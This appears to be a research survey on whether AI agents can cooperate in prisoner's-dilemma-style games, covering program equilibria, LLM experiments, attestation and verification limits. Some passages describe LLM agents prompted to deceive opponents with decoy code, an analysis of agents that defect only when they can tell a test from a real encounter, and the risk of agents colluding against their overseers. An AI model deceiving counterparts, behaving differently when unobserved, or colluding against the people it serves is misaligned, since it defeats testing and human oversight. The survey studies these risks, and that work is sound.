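- **Reputation.** Models change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A detailed version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
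- **Mediation.** A model can let a mediator choose its action. The mediator's rule is public and can depend on who else has delegated, so it can cooperate only when both players delegate.
- **Contracts.** Models can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

With the payoffs used here, a contract could require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 points. Against a cooperator, Row would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Against a defector, Row would get 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so cooperating would be the dominant choice. The models had to devise such contracts, or the mediators' rules, themselves. Each model proposed one, and they voted on which to use.

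In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each act of cooperation therefore adds 1 point to the total, so the average rate of cooperation can be calculated from the average payoff. The table gives that rate and the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved across four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. "After selection" means after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics.

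| Mechanism | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | After selection | Share of gain, four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 98% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | – | 32% | – |
| Reputation, detailed | 36% | – | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Repetition did nearly as well as mediation and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, but fell behind them when the other games were included. Selection eliminated the little cooperation that occurred without a mechanism. It made cooperation almost universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, because the models that used those mechanisms badly died out.

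Models were weakest at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory of repeated play predicts. Giving them detailed information about a partner's past produced worse results than giving them the simple version.

The models' explanations of their choices mostly referred to their own payoffs and to equilibrium play, and hardly ever to social norms. This is consistent with the models cooperating because a mechanism gave them a higher payoff for doing so, although a written explanation may not reveal what produced the choice. Tewolde and colleagues left games with visible source code to future work.

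### Predicting what a program will do

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied such games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first checked whether language models could understand strategic code. Their test, SPARC, contains 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that people wrote for an online library. A model reads a program and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

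Programs in the library often have revealing names and comments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore prepared a second version without comments or meaningful class names, and a third in which they scrambled nearly every name. Here are the results for six of the twelve models. All except the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were instructed to think step by step.

| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Names scrambled |
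|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost little accuracy when the names were removed, so they were following the logic of the code and not just recognising labels. Thinking step by step helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 percent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

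An accuracy of 88 percent would be more than enough for the dilemma used here if it also held for telling conditional cooperators from defectors. A player with that accuracy would cooperate with 88 percent of conditional cooperators and 12 percent of defectors, a difference of 0.76, when cooperation needs a difference of only one third. But SPARC's task is easier, because it gives tit-for-tat and CooperateBot the same label. Both cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator, even though only tit-for-tat punishes defection. The programs also weren't written to deceive a reader.

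### Programs that a language model wrote

In the main experiment, Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two agents based on the model each described a strategy in English and turned it into a Python program, and the programs then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program received its opponent's current source code as text. After the match, both agents could study the opponent's code and write a new program. They did this for ten matches, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the whole sequence ten times for each pairing. They gave the agents one of three objectives:

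- A *payoff-maximising* agent was to get the highest score it could and defend that score.
- A *cooperative* agent was also to maximise its score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming its opponent.
- A *deceptive* agent was to maximise its score and consider misleading its opponent, including through the logic or presentation of its code.

All three types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents somewhat, but deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the average payoff for each pairing but not how often both sides cooperated.

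The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents found that variants of tit-for-tat did nearly as well as anything else and were hard to exploit. The agents still reacted to each other between matches. GPT-4o judged that only 9.9 percent of the new strategies had no link to the opponent's previous program. But within a match, the later programs mostly responded to moves, as in ordinary repeated play, with code as an aid to planning.

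In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare their opponent's code with their own, using methods such as keyword searches, and cooperate if the two are similar. Ten pairs of separately written programs played 20 rounds each. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. The published counts imply that, leaving out each pair's last round, both programs cooperated in 153 of 190 rounds, or about 81 percent. After a round in which both cooperated, each program cooperated again in the next round in 305 of 306 cases.

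These programs avoided CliqueBot's difficulty with small differences in text, but it is unclear how much comparing code contributed to their cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that followed that advice and ignored each other's code would have cooperated in every round.

### Deception and selection

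Only deceptive agents often wrote programs that the judge classified as feints, meaning that they were designed mainly to mislead. The most detailed example comes from the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. The plan included a decoy function and comments that misdescribed the method.

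The finished program has no comments, which the instructions for writing code had ruled out, and its simulation is in plain view. It also uses a rule copied from the opponent's previous program and never reads the current one. The judge saw the agent's English plan as well as its code, but the opponent saw only the code, so the label "feint" may reflect an intention to deceive even when the code would not have fooled anyone.

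Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate replicator dynamics among the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. This does not show that defection was stable, because the types differ in their instructions, and deceptive agents may still write programs that cooperate with each other.

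Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose, because the simulation compares only three sets of instructions given to one model, not all the programs a player could submit.

### Strategies written in prose

Language models can also interpret strategies, including ones that are not programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces the code with short documents in English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally or takes it all, and the recipient has no say. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

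A single round is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, but every pair of strategies plays twice, with the roles reversed, and the combined payoffs form one. Glass measures payoffs on a scale where extra money matters less the more a player has. Two players who share get 6.87 each, and two who take get 4.11 each. If only one takes, the taker gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. Sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68 and raises the other's by 3.43, about five times as much, compared with three times in the dilemma used here. Sharing is thus worthwhile if it raises the probability that the other player shares by about 20 percentage points, instead of about 33.

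The nine strategies also played copies of themselves:

| Strategy | Shares if the recipient… | Strategies it shared with | Strategies that shared with it | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | is cooperative but not too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | follows norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.3 |
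| Anti-exploiter | seems cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | would share with its own copies | 8 | 7 | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | bases its decision on who it faces | 7 | 6 | 52.9 |
| Generous | (always shares) | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | (never shares) | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. If the documents had been hidden, no decision could have depended on the recipient's strategy, and the payoffs imply that a player who always took would have gained 0.68 in every round as dictator. Glass ran no tournament with hidden strategies, so the experiment does not measure the effect of visibility.

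Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperators and punish defectors, but they took from each other because they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, much as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, because Generous helps defectors. Chivalry punishes any agent that takes from Generous. In simulated populations under strong selection, about 80 percent of random starting mixtures ended with equal shares of Cooperation coalition, Mirror and Conditional cooperator, and with Generous almost extinct. In the rest, Chivalry spread and Generous survived.

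Mirror's first place depends on how the judge handles a familiar circularity. When two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their rule. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity for FairBot, but Mirror's rule does not mention proof. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. In a published example that raised the same question, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and treated mutual sharing as the natural outcome. Glass acknowledges that logic does not require this outcome but defends it as what Mirror's author probably intended.

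Other judges made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. But all three applied strategies they had been given, so the tournament shows how models interpret a conditional promise but doesn't show whether they would make one.

### Verification, training or recognition

A language model might cooperate because it has checked the other player's program, because training made it cooperative, or because it recognises a textbook game and repeats the textbook advice. None of these experiments fully separates the three explanations.

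To test for verification, an experimenter could have the same models play with and without the code visible, changing nothing else. For a stricter test, the experimenter could replace the opponent's program with one that defects, keep the history of play the same, and see whether the model's choice changes. Playing a single round would also rule out tit-for-tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did none of this, and their programs relied less on code as the matches went on. Affonso's models often cooperated with no code to check, so cooperation in a repeated game is weak evidence of verification.

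The evidence for training is stronger. Affonso found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Cooperation rates fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. All these models played the same games, so the games alone can't explain the difference. However, OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so not all of the company's newer models show such a steep decline. Developers also change many things between models, so comparing one model before and after a particular stage of training would be more informative.

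Models also tend to cooperate when they write whole strategies instead of choosing single moves. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Willis and colleagues in which cooperative strategies prevailed under most prompts. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's repeated games, consistently defected in the single encounter set up by Tewolde and colleagues. They also told the model to maximise its own points, so either difference could explain the defection.

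Results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. The newest commercial models that played in these experiments were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 took part only as judges.

It is harder to rule out that the models recognized the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso used neutral labels, as did Tewolde and colleagues, but a model could still recognize the game from its payoffs. Affonso's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many discussions of the dilemma. The prompt that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used names the game, and they acknowledge that writing about strategy in the training data may have influenced the programs. Scrambling the names in SPARC shows that a model can predict a program without familiar labels, but it does not show that the model would choose the same move in an unfamiliar game.

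The Coin Game offers a partial comparison, because it has no famous solution like tit-for-tat. Cooperative agents were competitive in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Coin Game. This difference would be expected if knowledge of the textbook game had helped them, but the Coin Game is also harder to program. A better control would disguise the prisoner's dilemma with new payoffs and a new story, and also present the familiar story with payoffs that no longer make it a dilemma. A model that followed the textbook would change its play when the dilemma was disguised, but would keep playing the same way when the familiar story was no longer a dilemma. Affonso planned to vary the story but did not do so at scale.

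None of the studies reports a program that, without prompting, made its cooperation conditional on a proof. Kimi K2's programs could parse an opponent's code, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not include formal verification. The closest the models came was comparing texts and simulating an opponent's next move. Mirror's rule resembles FairBot's, but Glass supplied it, and the judges applied it by interpretation. No one has tested whether a model with a proof checker would write something like FairBot.

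## Whether real AI agents meet the conditions

The theorems about programs that read each other assume that each program sees the other's full code, that this code is what runs, and that the important facts about the code have short proofs. Few AI agents in use today meet these conditions. Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that mutual transparency could in theory build trust between agents but had yet to find practical applications. Cloud companies already sell hardware that can certify which program is running, but nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will do.

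### Seeing the other agent's code

An AI agent usually consists of a language model, a set of tools and written instructions called a system prompt. All of these are part of its "program" in the sense of the theorems, and companies rarely reveal them all. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can often query a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Two agents may know only that they belong to the same model family or come from the same company. Some developers publish their models' weights, but these do not reveal what instructions a particular agent has received. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) regard system prompts as trade secrets and think it unrealistic to require developers to run their agents openly for public audits.

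A commenter on LaVictoire's announcement of the PrudentBot results expected reliable access to a stranger's source code to be rare, and wrote that most real-world cooperation involves kinship, repetition or reputation. Repetition and reputation work without access to code, but partners must be able to recognise each other later. This is a problem for software agents because their owners can easily create and delete them, so Hammond and colleagues suggest unique identifiers that would let agents build reputations.

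### Checking which program is running

In the model of Critch and colleagues, every program receives a valid copy of its opponent's code. Real agents would need evidence that the copy is valid. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a company can advertise one model and serve a smaller one, because its customers see only the answers. Identity credentials do not solve this problem because, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

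The main solution is remote attestation, which relies on a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated region of a computer that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. Jin and colleagues describe the procedure:

- When a program loads, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
- After the program produces an output, the hardware signs a document containing this hash and a second hash of the input and output.
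- The verifier checks the signature using a key published by the hardware or cloud company, then checks that both hashes match its own calculations.

In their tests, this procedure caught all 10 attempts to alter the program, all 100 to alter the output and all 100 to alter the signed document. Verification took about five milliseconds. Running inside the protected environment slowed the system by 25 to 38 percent, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

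However, the program that Jin and colleagues attested was a guardrail, which filters an agent's responses. To keep the agent private, they loaded it afterwards without measuring it. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the document could show which service the program called but not which model ran there. The guardrail could also fail. A content filter they used caught only 54 percent of unsafe material, and they therefore warn against treating the certificate as proof of safety. A verifier who knows which program is running still has to work out what it does.

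Some designs cover the whole agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system called Omega, in which each agent's messages include a fingerprint of its full software configuration. Other agents can check this fingerprint before agreeing to work with the agent. This would be enough for CliqueBot, which could compare its opponent's fingerprint with its own without reading any weights or prompts.

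FairBot needs to know what its opponent's code does, which is harder if that code is private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a proof can show that hidden code is safe, but it takes an attestation to show that a particular agent is running that code, and an attestation alone does not show that the code is safe. One remedy is for an auditor to inspect the private code and publish a verdict with the code's hash, so that an attestation can show that the agent runs the audited program. Column could then learn that Row's program never exploits a cooperator, but would have to trust the auditor instead of checking a proof.

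The hardware is also open to attack. In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), researchers built a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used mostly second-hand parts and spent less than $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of about $170,000. With the device, they extracted an Intel signing key from a machine with fully trusted status, which let them forge attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation checks while running programs with no protection. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

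The attack requires physical access to the machine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's owner has the most to gain from a forged attestation and may also own the machine. An attestation is therefore more convincing if the agent runs in the data centre of a company that both players trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now verify where the hardware is located.

Cryptography can replace trust in the hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then attaches to each answer a *zero-knowledge proof* that this model produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, but producing it takes a lot of computation. In figures collected by Xia and colleagues, one system takes about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). A commercial system called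 Attestable proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, though the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a proof arrives together with the action it certifies, so it can expose a switched program but cannot prevent the switch unless the rules accept only actions that come with a valid proof.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, probably come closest to the program game. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) notes that a contract's creator no longer controls it once it is deployed. Most blockchains also make the code public, so contracts could in principle analyze each other's code.

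Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study a simpler kind of commitment, in which each player's contract responds to the other's *action* instead of the other's program. The prisoner's dilemma has only four such contracts: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. If both players choose to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their contracts. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge their contracts by the best consistent outcome, which here is mutual cooperation, where each player gets 2. A player who switches to always defecting gets 0, because mutual defection becomes the only consistent outcome. A player who matches can also never get −1.

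In practice, each player would deposit money with a contract, and a coordinating contract would then find a consistent outcome and make the payments. This works when cooperating means paying money that the contract already holds. The contract cannot make an agent keep a secret or do careful work, because these happen outside the blockchain. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* also gives examples in which adding more contracts helps only one or a few of the players.

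### Proving what a neural network will do

In the theorems, FairBot's opponents are programs a few lines long, while a large language model has billions of weights and usually chooses its words partly at random. Researchers can prove some facts about neural networks, but mostly about networks much smaller than these.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition that shows what current tools attempt. Each problem specifies a network, a range of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that range. A typical problem is to prove that no tiny change to an image's pixels will change how the network classifies it. Many of the tools calculate how far the values in each layer can vary, and split the input range into smaller pieces if these bounds are too loose to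 prove the property.

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, less than half a percent of the size of a 31-billion-parameter language model. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is particularly hard to verify. The competition's main transformer benchmark used two image classifiers, which its designers deliberately kept small, at fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

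The benchmark closest to language was a set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One was meant to recognise when a person asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tools had to prove that the classifier gave the right answer for every list within a certain range. The proofs covered the classifier but not the language model.

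A proof about a network may also not hold exactly for the network that runs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to use fixed versions of the software that checks answers, because rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The tools can also have bugs, so the competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that "prove" false statements. FairBot would need similar precautions, because it is unexploitable only if its proofs are sound.

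AI is making the proofs easier to produce. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on the tool that came second in the competition, under the direction of two researchers over two months. But a prover needs a precise statement to prove, such as "DupocBot returns Cooperate". "This agent will negotiate in good faith" lacks a precise definition, and a better prover cannot supply one.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network as it produces an answer, can provide evidence about how a model makes its decisions, but not a guarantee that covers every input. Xia and colleagues similarly note that "fingerprints" in a network's internal activity can help identify the model behind an answer but offer only statistical assurance. Such evidence could still be enough for an agent that cooperates when its opponent is very likely to cooperate, provided the evidence would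 look different if the opponent planned to defect.

### Staying unchanged until the action

Even a perfect inspection is of little use if the owner can change the agent afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties for program equilibrium. If the agent is a language model, adding one sentence to its instructions may be enough to change it. A standard attestation does not rule this out, because it covers the code and configuration at launch, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also certifying that an agent's observed actions stay within its authorised job. That would reveal some kinds of misconduct, but only after the agent had acted.

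In a single encounter, the agent only has to stay unchanged between being inspected and acting, which may take seconds. Occasional human intervention in that period need not ruin cooperation. Suppose Row's owner secretly overrules the agent and defects in 5 percent of encounters. Column still averages 2 × 0.95 − 1 × 0.05 = 1.85 by cooperating, far more than the 0 from mutual defection. But Row's owner gains a point from every intervention, so Column needs a reason to believe that interventions will remain rare.

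An AI agent's commitment would be most convincing if its owner could not intervene at all. Hammond and colleagues warn that this gives people an incentive to hand control to AI agents, even where human oversight is important. They compare this to the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which was designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Automation made the threat more believable but left little chance of stopping a mistaken launch. Credible commitments also make extortion easier. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the commitments that AI agents may make and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change.

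### When an agent can recognise a test

If an agent's code is private or too complicated to analyse, another player can test the agent instead. An agent that cooperates in all of 20 independent tests probably has a cooperation rate above 86 percent in such tests, since an agent with a lower rate would pass all 20 less than 5 percent of the time. These results are weak evidence of how the agent will act in the real encounter if it can tell a test from the real encounter.

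Suppose Column tests Row's agent once and cooperates if the agent cooperates in the test. Row's agent defects whenever it notices a certain sign, such as a working payment account. The sign appears with probability s in the real encounter and f in the test. Column therefore cooperates with probability 1 − f, and Row's agent with probability 1 − s. Row averages

3(1 − f) − (1 − s) = 2 + s − 3f.

This is more than 2, the payoff from always cooperating, if s is more than three times f. With s = 0.3 and f = 0.05, for example, Row averages 2.15. If Column requires ten successful tests instead of one, Row's average falls to about 1.10, because the sign will often appear in at least one of them. But if the sign never appears in tests, Row's deviation is undetectable, however many tests Column requires.

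Good tests must therefore include anything an agent might take as a sign that the encounter is real. Hammond and colleagues suggest "honeypots", tests in which an agent appears to be unobserved, to catch agents that defect only when they believe nobody is watching.

### What each route to cooperation requires

| Route | What an agent needs | Main obstacle for current AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Reliable evidence that both programs are identical | Any difference in version, prompt or tools breaks the match |
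| Simulation | The ability to run the opponent as it would run in the real encounter | Weights and prompts are often private, and the agent may recognise a simulation |
| Proof | The opponent's code, a precise definition of cooperation and a short enough proof | Language models are too large and complex |
| Similarity | Evidence that the other player's choice depends enough on one's own | Different prompts and roles weaken the dependence |

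Exact matching is technically the easiest of these, because attested fingerprints can establish it without revealing any code. But it works only if both owners agree on every detail of their agents. Simulation can cope with differences between agents and with large networks, but it requires more access to the opponent than any other method except proof. Similarity requires the least access, and copies of the same model come closest to meeting this condition. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents may often encounter others based on the same chatbot.

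The argument from similarity is stronger when more of the decision comes from the shared model. Suppose the model determines both agents' choices in a fraction w of encounters, so that they match. In the rest, each agent's prompt determines its choice, independently of the other's. The probability that Column cooperates is then higher by w if Row cooperates than if Row defects, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if w is above 1/3. If one agent is instructed to be fair and the other to win by any means, w may be much lower. Roles matter too. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which assigning roles to language models could lead to coercion or manipulation, even without instructions to behave that way.

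Randomness weakens the argument even for copies with identical prompts. If each copy cooperates half the time, independently of the other, the two make the same choice only half the time. Once Row knows that Column cooperates half the time, Row's own choice gives it no further evidence about Column's. A causal reasoner also would not cooperate on the basis of similarity alone.

### Who benefits when AI agents cooperate

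Hammond and colleagues identify the inability to make credible commitments as a major cause of damaging conflict, so agents that could trust each other might avoid losses for the people they represent. But credible commitments could also sustain collusion against those people, for example between agents whose job is to check each other's work. Duclaux and colleagues therefore hold that designers should decide how transparent agents are to each other in each setting.
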